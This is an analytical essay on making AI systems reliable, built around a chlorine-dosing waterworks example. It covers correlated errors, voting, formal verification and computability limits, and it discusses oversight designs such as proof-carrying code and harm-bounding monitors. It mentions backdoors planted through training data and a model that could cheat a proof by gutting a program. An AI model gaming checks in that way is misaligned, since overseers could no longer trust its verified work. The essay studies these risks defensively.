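If two models each have an error rate p of 10% and the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.3, both are wrong 3.7% of the time. Reducing ρ to 0.2 lowers this to 2.8%, while halving p instead lowers it to 1.7%. This fits what Gorbett and colleagues measured. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, shared errors rose slightly.

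Greater capability therefore reduces shared failures by reducing failures overall. But the formula also shows how little a second opinion adds once the models are good. When p is small, p² is negligible and the chance that both models fail is close to ρp. Suppose two dosing systems each make a serious error once in a million decisions. If their errors were independent, they would fail together once in a trillion decisions. If ρ is 0.3, they fail together about three times in ten million, so adding the second system reduces failures only by a factor of about three. At the reliability a waterworks needs, nearly all the benefit of redundancy comes from independent errors, and the studies have repeatedly failed to find such independence.

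Engineers also can't easily establish independence by testing. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability. To be 95% confident that two programs fail together less than once in 100 million decisions, the city would need about 300 million decisions without a joint failure. At one decision a minute, that would take 570 years. Simulation would be quicker, but the simulator could itself be a shared source of error.

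The most promising course is to look deliberately for common causes of failure, as Knight and Leveson say hardware designers do, and then change the design to remove them. A very capable AI might be excellent at this. It could list the assumptions its dosing programs share and write a new version that avoids each one. But it would miss the assumptions it makes without noticing, and all its programs would contain those.

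### A million steps without an error

The best demonstration of what voting can do for AI is MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle by making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* attributes this result to three features of the design.

MAKER gave each move to a new call of a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, which received only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position. MAKER requested answers for each step until one answer led every other by three votes. It discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), because the researchers had found that confused reasoning tends to produce both problems.

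If each answer is right with probability p, and wrong answers always agree with each other, then the correct answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

The model's error rate was roughly one in a thousand. At that rate, a single run of a million moves without voting has essentially no chance of success. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%, using a little over three million calls. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of calls grows as w log w, as in von Neumann's circuits.

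Splitting the task so finely was essential. If each call had handled 10,000 moves, almost no two answers would have matched, and the paper's cost formula implies that the task would have cost more than 10,000 times as much.

Errors were nearly, but not completely, independent. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong in both. In the full run, some steps were much harder for the model than others, for no reason the researchers could see, and one took 18 rounds of voting. When the researchers accepted long or repaired answers, the first two votes on a step were both wrong far more often than they would be if errors were independent. Discarding those answers removed many of these joint errors, which limit how reliable voting can be, though it hardly changed the average error rate.

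The puzzle suited the method unusually well. Each move has one correct answer, a program can check whether two answers match exactly, and a few lines of text describe everything that matters about the position. The researchers knew the correct moves beforehand, so they could measure p before paying for the full run. They also supplied the strategy, and if it had been wrong, it would have been a common-cause failure across a million steps, with every vote confirming it. The paper distinguishes executing a plan from having the insight to make one, and leaves the second mostly to future work.

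Some of the waterworks' job resembles the puzzle, such as converting a flow reading into a valve position by a fixed rule, but deciding whether a sensor has started to drift does not. Calling one model several times with the same misleading reading will probably produce the same answer each time.

### When every copy faithfully stores a mistake

Suppose an engineer, or the AI itself, updates the waterworks software and enters the maximum chlorine dose as 40 milligrams per litre instead of 4. The computer stores the new number with a strong error-correcting code and sends it to all five copies. The code now protects the wrong number, so if a cosmic ray damaged it, the system would restore it to 40.

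An error-correcting code compares what is stored now with what the computer stored earlier. It holds no information about what should have been stored, so it cannot detect a bad change that the computer stored correctly. Forethought accepts this limit, writing that digital error correction ensures correct storage and execution but does not protect against unwelcome changes that arise when a program processes its data correctly. An AI that learns on the job constantly changes itself in this way, and some of those changes could alter its goals. Keeping an old version to restore helps once somebody has noticed that the new one is wrong.

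The gap in Leake's sketch is that error-correcting codes would not fix mistakes in the second AI's design or check what it learned. They could only keep it as it was when the first AI launched it, mistakes included, and only until it learned something.

### Does monitoring need ever more monitoring?

Ellen argues, drawing on Landry's work, that every layer of a computer system brings its own kinds of error. Engineers guard against flipped bits with spare copies, against garbled network messages with checksums, and against malicious programs with lists of known viruses. An attacker can also plant a hidden trigger in a neural network by tampering with its training data, and the older defences don't protect against this. Ellen concludes that success in correcting errors at one layer is little evidence that they can be corrected at the next, where errors are also harder to define.

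The experiments on shared faults support him. Knight and Leveson's computers executed the students' programs properly, and the shared faults were in the programs' geometry. But each layer may not need a wholly new defence, because a check near the top can catch faults from all the layers below it, though it is hard to know what to measure there. For example, a chlorine meter at a customer's tap registers an overdose whether the cause was a flipped bit, a virus or a bad update.

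Ellen's second claim is that monitoring can never keep up with the code it monitors. He argues that it takes many pieces of code to work out the effects that one piece has on its hardware and surroundings, and that those pieces have effects of their own that need monitoring. If each unit of code needs r units to monitor it, and those units need monitoring at the same rate, the total is 1 + r + r² + r³ and so on. This total is about 1.11 units if r is 0.1, but it grows without limit if r is 1 or more.

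The outcome therefore depends on r, which varies with what the monitor has to detect. For Ellen's task, tracking every physical side effect of a circuit, r may well be above 1, because a complete simulation of one transistor takes a great many transistors. For a narrower task, r can be tiny. Hamming's code needs seven check bits for 64 bits of data, a ratio of 0.11, and it also corrects errors in the check bits, so it needs no second layer of checking. Von Neumann's voters were as unreliable as the parts they checked, but they needed no second layer either, because each round of voting corrected errors from the previous round.

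He also argues that inspection takes time, and that a harmful effect may escape before the monitor finishes. This is a serious problem for a system that acts as fast as it computes. If the system acts slowly, the controller can hold each command until the checks are complete. For example, a dosing system that moves a valve once a minute has billions of processor cycles available for checks between moves.

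The natural reply to Ellen is that a system only has to keep its harmful side effects within bounds, not track all of them. Forethought makes a similar point about AI systems that supervise others, which might be able to block catastrophic actions even if they can't judge the value of every action. Engineers were already working this way in the 1980s. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that runs two separately written programs and turns the signals red if their outputs differ. They also describe an Airbus whose flap controls disconnect in the same situation so that backup procedures can take over. Both designs work without identifying which program is wrong, or why. The waterworks could go further and feed its chlorine from a tank too small to poison anyone, which would limit the harm no matter how the software behaved.

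Bounding harm in this way has two weaknesses. It requires a safe state to fall back on, and a city can't shut off its water for a week the way a railway can stop its trains. Someone must also have anticipated the harm, since a cap on chlorine doesn't prevent lead contamination. Ellen would say that the unlisted effects are the ones that accumulate, which is hard to rule out over centuries and a whole planet. Engineers can check the worst that each output could do when a controller runs a few pumps and valves, but an AI that can write to the internet, hire people and redesign its own hardware has far too many outputs to check this way.

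## Machine-checked proofs that software is correct

Voting and error-correcting codes do not change the program, so they cannot remove a flaw that every copy contains. A proof can show that a program has no such flaw. If a theorem covers every input a dosing program could receive, nobody has to guess which input will expose a bug, and every faithful copy has the same guarantee.

### The procedure on a very small program

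To prove that software is correct, an engineer writes a specification, a program, and a proof that the program meets the specification. A proof checker then checks each step of the proof. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a test of how well AI models write verified code, requires a model to supply all three.

Suppose the waterworks must never dose chlorine above 4 milligrams per litre. A safeguard receives a requested dose r, as a whole number, and passes it on unless it exceeds 4. In the proof language Lean, the program, its specification and its proof take four lines:

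```
def dose (r : Nat) : Nat := if r > 4 then 4 else r

theorem dose_at_most_4 (r : Nat) : dose r ≤ 4 := by
  unfold dose
  split <;> omega
```

The line that starts with "def" is the program. The line that starts with "theorem" is the specification, which states that the output is at most 4 for every whole number r. The rest is the proof. It replaces "dose" with its definition, splits the problem into two cases, and passes each case to a routine that handles simple arithmetic. The output is 4 if r is above 4, and r otherwise. Lean turns the proof into elementary logical steps, and its checker confirms them.

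Testing could not establish the same thing. If r is a 64-bit number, it has about 18 billion billion possible values, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need 585 years to test them. The proof covers them all in two cases, but it establishes only what the theorem states. For example, a program that always returned zero would satisfy the same theorem and leave the water undisinfected.

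### Why the prover does not have to be trustworthy

A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points out that the proof system Metamath has a checker of only 300 lines of Python, which can check any proof from the standard axioms of mathematics in time proportional to the proof's length. The checkers in Lean and in Rocq, a similar language, are larger but do the same job.

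Good intermediate results greatly shorten the search for a proof. If each step of a 40-step proof offers two options, there are about a trillion candidates. A prover that correctly guesses the halfway result can search for two 20-step proofs instead, with about two million candidates in total. In the chip proofs that Yudkowsky described in 2008, engineers had to supply these guesses. AI models can now produce many of them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

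Since the checker examines every step, the prover doesn't have to be careful or even honest. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that this makes writing proofs a good task for language models. If a model produces nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

Machine-checked proofs work only if the *trusted base* is sound, meaning everything that must be right for a proof to mean anything: the checker, the hardware, the specification and, in many projects, the compiler that translates the program into machine code. If the checker has a flaw that lets a false proof through, a stronger prover is more likely to find it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this danger in mind, and that a separate tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate them.

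### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

Tegmark and Omohundro expected advanced AI to make such proofs routine. They noted that the share of Metamath's theorems that AI could prove without help had risen from 56.5% in 2020 to 82.6% in 2022. They wanted software to carry a proof of its own safety, an idea the computer scientist George Necula had proposed in 1998, and hardware to run only software that had one. At the waterworks, the AI could rewrite the dosing program any number of times, but the pump controller would accept a new version only if it came with a valid proof. The AI could write the code and the proof but would have no part in writing the checker. People would keep control of the specification, with AI helping them to complete it.

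With a machine-checked proof, the city would not need to know whether the AI meant well. Tegmark and Omohundro stress that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible.

They also argue that proof is the only way to be sure a system is safe. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful hostile AI may find it. This holds for a machine that engineers have described completely, because a list of every state it can reach would itself be a proof. But the shortest proof could be far too long to find or store, so a city that fails to find one can't tell whether its system is unsafe or only hard to prove safe.

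### What AI has proved so far

Tests from 2025 already showed fast progress. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that a checker would accept. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus use an automated solver that fills in many of the proof steps, while a Lean user has to supply more of them. The tasks also differed between languages, so the scores are not directly comparable.

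A score of 27% would be disastrous for a system that doses water, but it matters much less for a prover because the checker rejects every failed attempt before anyone relies on it. If a model had a 27% chance of proving a given theorem on each independent attempt, it would find a proof within ten attempts 96% of the time. In practice, attempts are not independent, and some theorems are beyond a given model no matter how often it tries.

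On an easier test, in which models only restore missing hints to Dafny programs, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the 96% counts a task as solved if any of the models solved it, and that the best single model reached about 89%. Combining the models' results this way is reasonable for proofs, because the checker shows which model succeeded. All these scores predate the large projects of autumn 2026, so they probably understate what models can do now.

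Before AI, the usual example of how much work verification takes was seL4, a microkernel (the small innermost part of an operating system). It took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify, according to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026). In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the start-up Theorem.

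In the project Lim and colleagues describe, each library already had at least one *fuzz harness*, a short test program that feeds the library random data to try to make it crash. The project compiled library and harness into a single program for RISC-V, a family of processors, and added checks that turn a memory error into a crash. A tool then used formal descriptions of the processor and the Linux operating system to generate the specification, which was roughly that this program never crashes. Claude wrote a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's checker confirmed it. When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and wrote the proof for the patched version instead. A model could cheat by rewriting a program so that it does almost nothing and therefore cannot crash, so the project penalised patches, and people audited them.

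The theorems cover 239 test programs. Each theorem states that on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program finishes normally, with no memory violation and no failed internal check, whatever the modelled operating system does. The model covers only single-threaded programs, which run one sequence of instructions at a time. Some of the test programs also check a richer property, such as whether a file is unchanged after being compressed and decompressed, and their proofs cover that too. Raising the 64-megabyte limit requires generating a new specification and repeating the proof.

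The project found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only on inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing would be unlikely to reach. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a total of about 180 million for the whole set. Reading them all at ten lines a minute in ordinary working hours would take one person about 150 years, but the checker makes that unnecessary.

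Comparing this with seL4's twenty person-years makes the AI look better than it should, though, because the seL4 proof showed that the kernel does what a detailed specification describes, whereas most of the library proofs show only that a particular test never crashes. A fairer comparison is with xv6, a small teaching operating system. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude agents to verify its 6,657-line kernel in 102 days, including the time they spent building their verification framework. For two people, this is at most a little over half a person-year.

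Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages in response. The theorem covers eight processor cores running at once and power failures at any moment, and it is a much stronger guarantee than freedom from crashes. It does not guarantee that the system will print anything, so they suggest running it to check that it does. They also have not proved that one program cannot leak data to another.

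In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs of stronger properties. Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the software that encrypts messages in the Signal app, including that an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. The proof is about 6.5 million lines long and depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust.

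### Where verified software has still gone wrong

AI agents also built lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any data under a gigabyte. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that another agent attacked the program with 105 million mutated or hand-made inputs and found no memory errors in the program's own code, but found one in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

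The runtime requested n + 24 bytes of memory to store n bytes. Arithmetic on 64-bit numbers wraps round to zero after the largest one. If a file's stated size was 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum came out as 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then copied in far more data than would fit. A malicious 156-byte file could trigger this. Every version of Lean 4 to that date had the bug. The proof had assumed that the runtime worked.

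The agent also crashed lean-zip with a file that had a stated size of several exabytes. This time the fault was in the unverified code that reads archive headers. Similarly, tests of the C compiler CompCert in 2011 found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages. These cases are evidence that verification works where engineers apply it, but users also depend on the unverified parts of a program.

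A model of the hardware can also be wrong. Besides 11 bugs in xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found one in the official formal description of RISC-V and another in the tool that translates that description into Lean. A proof based on a wrong description can be valid but not hold for the real processor. Verifying the compiled program, as the library, xv6 and Signal projects all did, removes the need to trust the compiler, but it makes the proof depend more on the description of the processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a first proof of this kind for x86, a much more common family of processors than RISC-V, and notes that x86 is harder to model.

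Even a proof checker can fail. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified proof checker for small programs that users load into the Linux kernel, and compares it with the checker from another system, BCF. A testing program gave both checkers about 64 million deliberately damaged proofs. Keel never crashed or hung. Some inputs made BCF's checker raise internal warnings, which would halt the whole machine if its owner had set the kernel to treat warnings as fatal. At the waterworks, a halt could stop the pumps, though this is a different failure from accepting a false proof.

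The most awkward case is a bug that survives even when all the trusted software works. Lim and colleagues constructed an example in the style of the 123 libraries. A program opens a 64-byte stream, reads 40 bytes, then asks for 40 more. Only 24 remain, but the library compares the request with the total size instead of the remainder, so it reads 16 bytes past the end. The usual fuzz harness would read once and close the stream. Claude's method would correctly prove that harness free of crashes, but ordinary users of the library would still run into the bug.

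### Neural networks are much harder to verify

All these projects verified conventional code, which a person or an AI wrote as a list of instructions. The models that wrote the proofs are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training. Tegmark and Omohundro thought such networks were too messy to verify formally, and expected that the powerful systems people eventually deploy would mostly not be neural networks.

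Their plan was to let a network learn a skill and then turn what it had learned into ordinary code with a proof of correctness. They argued that a network's advantage is in learning, because training can improve it through tiny changes to its numbers, which is impossible with the text of a program. After training, conventional code that does the same job might run just as efficiently.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggested two ways to make the conversion. An AI might write down its own knowledge as code, much as physicists wrote equations for what people already knew intuitively about how things fall. The two admit that this may require at least human-level intelligence, and that some researchers think it would then come too late, which is a problem for the timing claim. Alternatively, another AI could study the network's internal workings and extract the algorithm, which would automate mechanistic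 interpretability.

Converting a neural network into ordinary code has worked on small networks. In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues (2024) automated the conversion for networks trained on 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers, and recovered working Python code for 32 of them. Short programs for such tasks already existed, but nobody knows whether one exists for translating a novel or for noticing that a chlorine sensor has begun to drift. Converting a network into a program just as large and tangled would be of little use.

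Engineers can also try to verify a network directly. A common type of artificial neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, which creates two cases, like the branch in the dosing safeguard. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2^300 combinations of cases, a number with 91 digits, but a good solver can eliminate huge groups at once. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex to prove properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks for drones, each with 300 neurons. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and the properties concerned only a handful of numerical inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft.

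It is also becoming possible to prove which language model produced a particular answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs of this kind. With such a proof, the city could confirm that the model it had approved, and not a cheaper substitute or an intruder, had issued a command to the pumps, but not whether the command was a good one.

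For some purposes, nobody needs to verify the network. The safeguard above keeps the dose at or below 4 whatever number a network sends it, so proving that one line of code correct is enough. This works when a simple rule can separate acceptable outputs from dangerous ones. The city has no such rule for checking whether the AI has correctly diagnosed a failing pump.

### Which steps have become cheap

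Checking proofs already took little effort, and greater capability has now made finding them much easier, at least for conventional programs of moderate size whose requirements have been stated exactly. It has also made it easier to write code and fix the bugs that a failed proof exposes. This supports the view that greater capability would overcome obstacles of search. The need for twenty person-years of effort no longer looks like a permanent barrier to verifying most software, as it once did.

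People still made many of the decisions about what to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich laid out the overall plan, helped design the intermediate specifications, and wrote their agents instructions about three times as long as their paper. In the Signal project, a human guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while the provers worked on their own. Lim and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove, rather than how to prove it.

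Lim and colleagues used AI agents to read the documentation of 29 libraries and write harnesses that allow every legal sequence of calls, which would expose the bug in their example. They then checked the results by hand. These harnesses are harder to prove correct because a proof has to cover sequences of any length. Lim and colleagues have published them as challenges for other provers.

Keles worries that human judgement will not keep up with the growth of verified software. When verified systems were rare, they still had bugs, even though researchers reviewed their specifications carefully and built other systems on top of them. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold. If so, most of its specifications will get no such scrutiny. A specification is much shorter than its proof, but 26,000 trusted lines is still more than a city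 council could read and understand.

V(c), the complexity of what an AI can verify, has risen sharply, and an AI can now verify a small operating system of 8,725 machine instructions. S(c) is the complexity of the AI itself, which includes a neural network with billions of learned numbers. The proofs of 2026 do not show V(c) catching up with S(c), because they cover a different kind of system from the AIs that wrote them.

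## What logic and computational complexity rule out

The programs that AI systems verified in 2026 were far simpler than the AI systems themselves. Mathematicians proved long ago that no procedure can verify every program, and greater capability will not change that. Some critics think this means the gap in complexity can never close, but the proofs rule out less than people often suppose.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

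The *halting problem* is the task of determining whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program and input.

Suppose a program called H could always correctly determine whether any given program would finish on a given input. A programmer could then write a short program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P would finish if it received its own text as input. If H outputs "finishes", Contrary loops forever. If H outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops. When Contrary receives its own text, it therefore loops forever if H outputs that it finishes, and finishes if H outputs that it runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

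The argument doesn't depend on how H works or how clever its designer was. An AI running on a computer is a program, so it cannot be H either.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every question about what programs do, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Suppose the city had a checker that could decide, for any program, whether it would ever order more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre. For any program P that has no connection to the pumps, one could write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, orders 40 milligrams per litre. The new program exceeds the 4-milligram limit exactly when P finishes, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

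Rice's theorem covers only a program's behaviour. Other properties can be easy to check. For example, a computer can easily decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. But an AI system's reliability is a matter of how it behaves.

### What the theorems leave possible

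The two theorems rule out a checker that can take any program as input, always gives a verdict and is never wrong. A checker can have any two of these properties. For example, a pump controller that requires a safety proof with every program would reject some safe programs because nobody had proved them safe.

The theorems also do not imply that any particular program is impossible to prove correct. The safeguard that caps the chlorine dose has a four-line proof, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified a whole operating system kernel. The possibility claim is that some AI could verify itself and the systems it builds, and the theorems do not settle whether that is true. Turing's proof does refute the stronger claim that some AI could verify every program.

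Even some quite small programs are beyond the usual methods of proof. The number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any program with n states, in Turing's simple model of a computer, can take before it halts. Aaronson (2026), in an update to *Podcasts about the Topic*, reports that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot determine BB(230). If the axioms are consistent, at least one 230-state program runs forever, but nobody can prove this from the axioms. Aaronson and Adam Yedidia had shown the same for about 8,000 states in 2016, and a burst of AI-assisted work in October 2026 lowered the number. Mathematicians usually build such programs on purpose, though, for example to search for a contradiction in the axioms, and a dosing program does not need to do anything like that.

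### Designing systems so that they can be verified

In his 2024 exchange with Dickson, Omohundro said that people often cite the halting problem as an argument against verifying software. He answered that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design their own systems to be verifiable.

This answer seems right for conventional software. A city that cannot find a proof for one dosing program can ask for another with a simpler structure. Its engineers can allow only loops that repeat a fixed number of times, and add a timer that keeps the last safe dose if the program has not answered within 50 seconds. Every program written this way finishes, so the engineers don't need to solve the halting problem.

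These restrictions mean that a language in which every program finishes cannot express its own interpreter, a program that can run any program in that language. If it could, someone could write a program D that takes a program's text, runs that program on its own text, and adds one to the result. Since every program finishes, running D on its own text would produce a number, and that number would have to be one greater than itself. An interpreter that stops after a trillion steps avoids the contradiction, and most of the computations it cuts off would take longer than anyone would wait.

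The larger drawback is that engineers don't know how to write some useful programs in a form they can understand. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that Rice's theorem did little harm in practice because people knew how well-designed programs were supposed to work. With neural networks, he writes, people can mostly only look at the inputs and outputs. Fixed loops and a timer would guarantee that a network answers on time, but not that its answers are correct.

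### Can a learning system stay within such a design?

If a network keeps learning while in use, a proof about an earlier version may not hold for the current one. Gumbau Mezquita goes further, arguing that an algorithm can certify that a system will remain safe only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general. If so, no system that can modify itself without restriction can be verified to remain safe.

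His theorem models self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. It assumes, among other things, that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under those assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next change will alter its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the rule.

The conclusion about real systems goes further than the theorem supports. Suppose the waterworks network learns a new dosing policy every night, for ever, and all its orders pass through the safeguard that caps the dose at 4. The proof still covers every version of the network, because it holds for any number the network could send. The theorem's assumption also fails for a system that installs a successor only with a valid proof that the successor is safe, because no safe program then has an unsafe successor.

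So a learning system can stay within a verifiable design when a fixed, non-learning part can enforce the property in question, but such a part cannot enforce the quality of what the network has learned.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues from Rice's theorem, which rules out a universal verifier when the possible inputs are unlimited, even for systems that do not change. Melo and colleagues had proposed in 2025 to avoid this limit by building AI only from finite machines that are certain to halt, so that a verifier could in principle check every case. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that each such machine can be checked, but replies that a guarantee must also hold for whatever finite machine the system turns itself into next. He cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 result that no procedure can decide, for every requirement written in a standard logical language, whether it holds in all finite structures.

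But the city only has to verify one requirement, or a few hundred, rather than every requirement anyone could write. Some requirements, including the one about the dose, have proofs that cover machines of every size. Gumbau Mezquita's overall result is that no verifier can be fast, always be right and recognise every safe system at once. Designers of practical verifiers long ago accepted that their tools would refuse some safe systems, and at the waterworks a refusal usually means rewriting the system.

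### A safe system that cannot answer one question

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI, as it defines those terms. A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. To *trust* a system is to assume that it is safe. An *AGI* has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

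The simplest form of the proof uses a program that queries the AI system A about whether the program itself will finish. If A answers yes, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops at once. A safe A cannot answer yes, because that would make the answer false, so the program stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can therefore prove that the program finishes, but A can never give that answer.

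Improving A to handle this program does not help, because the same method produces another program that the improved version can't handle. A time limit doesn't help either. For any number of steps T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that provably does not finish within T steps. The proof is short, but a safe A has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps itself. They prove a similar result for a system that gives probabilities and only has to be right to within 25 percentage points.

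The mathematics looks sound, but the result depends heavily on the definition of trust, which describes the people around A rather than A itself. If everyone stopped assuming that A was safe, they would lose their proof that the program finishes. A would then no longer fall short of the AGI standard on that program, even though A had not changed.

People are in the same position as A. An honest engineer could not say yes about a program that loops forever if she says yes, but a colleague who trusted her could work out the right answer. So could a second AI that trusted A. Panigrahy and Sharan write that they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior, and that a safe and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

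At the waterworks, the result means a truthful AI would answer "don't know" about some very peculiar programs, which the city would not install. Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of safety covers only claims, so a controller that never said anything false could still overdose the water. The result matters more when an AI has to judge software that consults the AI, as its own next version might. They suggest, more speculatively, that such self-reference could become plausible in general-purpose systems. Löb's theorem, a related result, limits what a system can prove about its own proofs.

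### Checking one's own reading of the rules

*NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2025) asks whether an AI can check that it has correctly understood its instructions. In Young's model, the instructions contain ambiguous terms, each with two possible meanings, and constraints that rule out certain combinations of meanings. The AI has to determine whether any combination satisfies all the constraints.

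In Young's example, an AI must be helpful, be honest and protect privacy. "Helpful" could mean giving users what they request or serving their best interests. "Honest" could mean not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions, and "privacy" could mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. An AI that gives users what they request needs a record of the conversation, so "privacy" can't mean not recording conversations. An AI that actively corrects misconceptions may go against what users asked for, so "helpful" has to mean serving their best interests. Three terms with two meanings each give eight combinations to check, and n terms give 2^n.

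Young proves that this problem is as hard as *3-SAT*, a standard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT puzzle lists variables that can each be true or false, and conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Solving it means determining whether some choice of values meets every condition. Young turns each variable into an ambiguous term and each condition into a constraint, so a fast method for checking instructions would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

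Young infers from this that an AI cannot have fully checked its reading of a complex question of interpretation if it answers within a time people would accept. That doesn't follow for any particular case, because the theorem concerns the hardest instructions of each size. Twenty terms with two possible meanings each have about a million combinations, which a computer can try in about a second. A quick answer is a reason to ask how the AI checked its reading, but it doesn't prove that the check was incomplete.

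The model also tests something easier than understanding. Five of the eight combinations in Young's example satisfy both constraints, so an AI could pass the test with a reading its designers never intended. The designers would have to tell it which of the five they meant, because more computing power would not show this. In a companion paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), Young argues that any specification of a concept like harm is bound to be incomplete, and proposes physical limits that hold whatever the software does, such as a chlorine tank too small to poison anyone.

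### How the cost of checking grows

A computer's memory is finite, so in principle a verifier can check a program by going through every state the program could reach. In practice there are far too many states, because each extra bit of memory doubles the number. A controller with one kilobyte of memory, or 8,192 bits, has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has about 10^44 positions. A computer checking a billion positions a second would take about 3 × 10^27 years to go through them all.

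A proof can cover all those states at once, but complexity theory gives some reason to think that finding one will sometimes be very slow.

Fortnow illustrates the point in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, since it has only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying all of them. *NP* is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and a problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Both 3-SAT and the Facebook problem are NP-hard. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying neural networks of the type used for drone collision avoidance is NP-hard too. Checking even one fixed machine may be harder still for some requirements.

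NP-hardness describes the worst case, and the cases that engineers care about are often much easier. SAT solvers, which are programs for 3-SAT and similar puzzles, guess values for some variables and follow the consequences. When they reach a contradiction, they identify which guesses caused it and add a condition that rules out that combination. This method, conflict-driven clause learning, solves many practical puzzles that would be hopeless by trial and error, and many verification tools rely on it. Fortnow wrote in 2025 that NP-hardness, once a reason to give up on a problem, is now a reason to try other approaches.

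### A conjectured limit that AI refuted

Turing and Rice proved their results, so no future discovery can reverse them. Most limits on how much computation a problem requires are less certain because they depend on unproved assumptions. For example, NP-hard problems are all slow to solve in the worst case only if P ≠ NP, which means that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

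Many results rely on an even stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Under a version called the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly, no method for puzzles with longer conditions does much better than trying all 2^n possibilities. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow admitted that nobody could be completely confident of such assumptions but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

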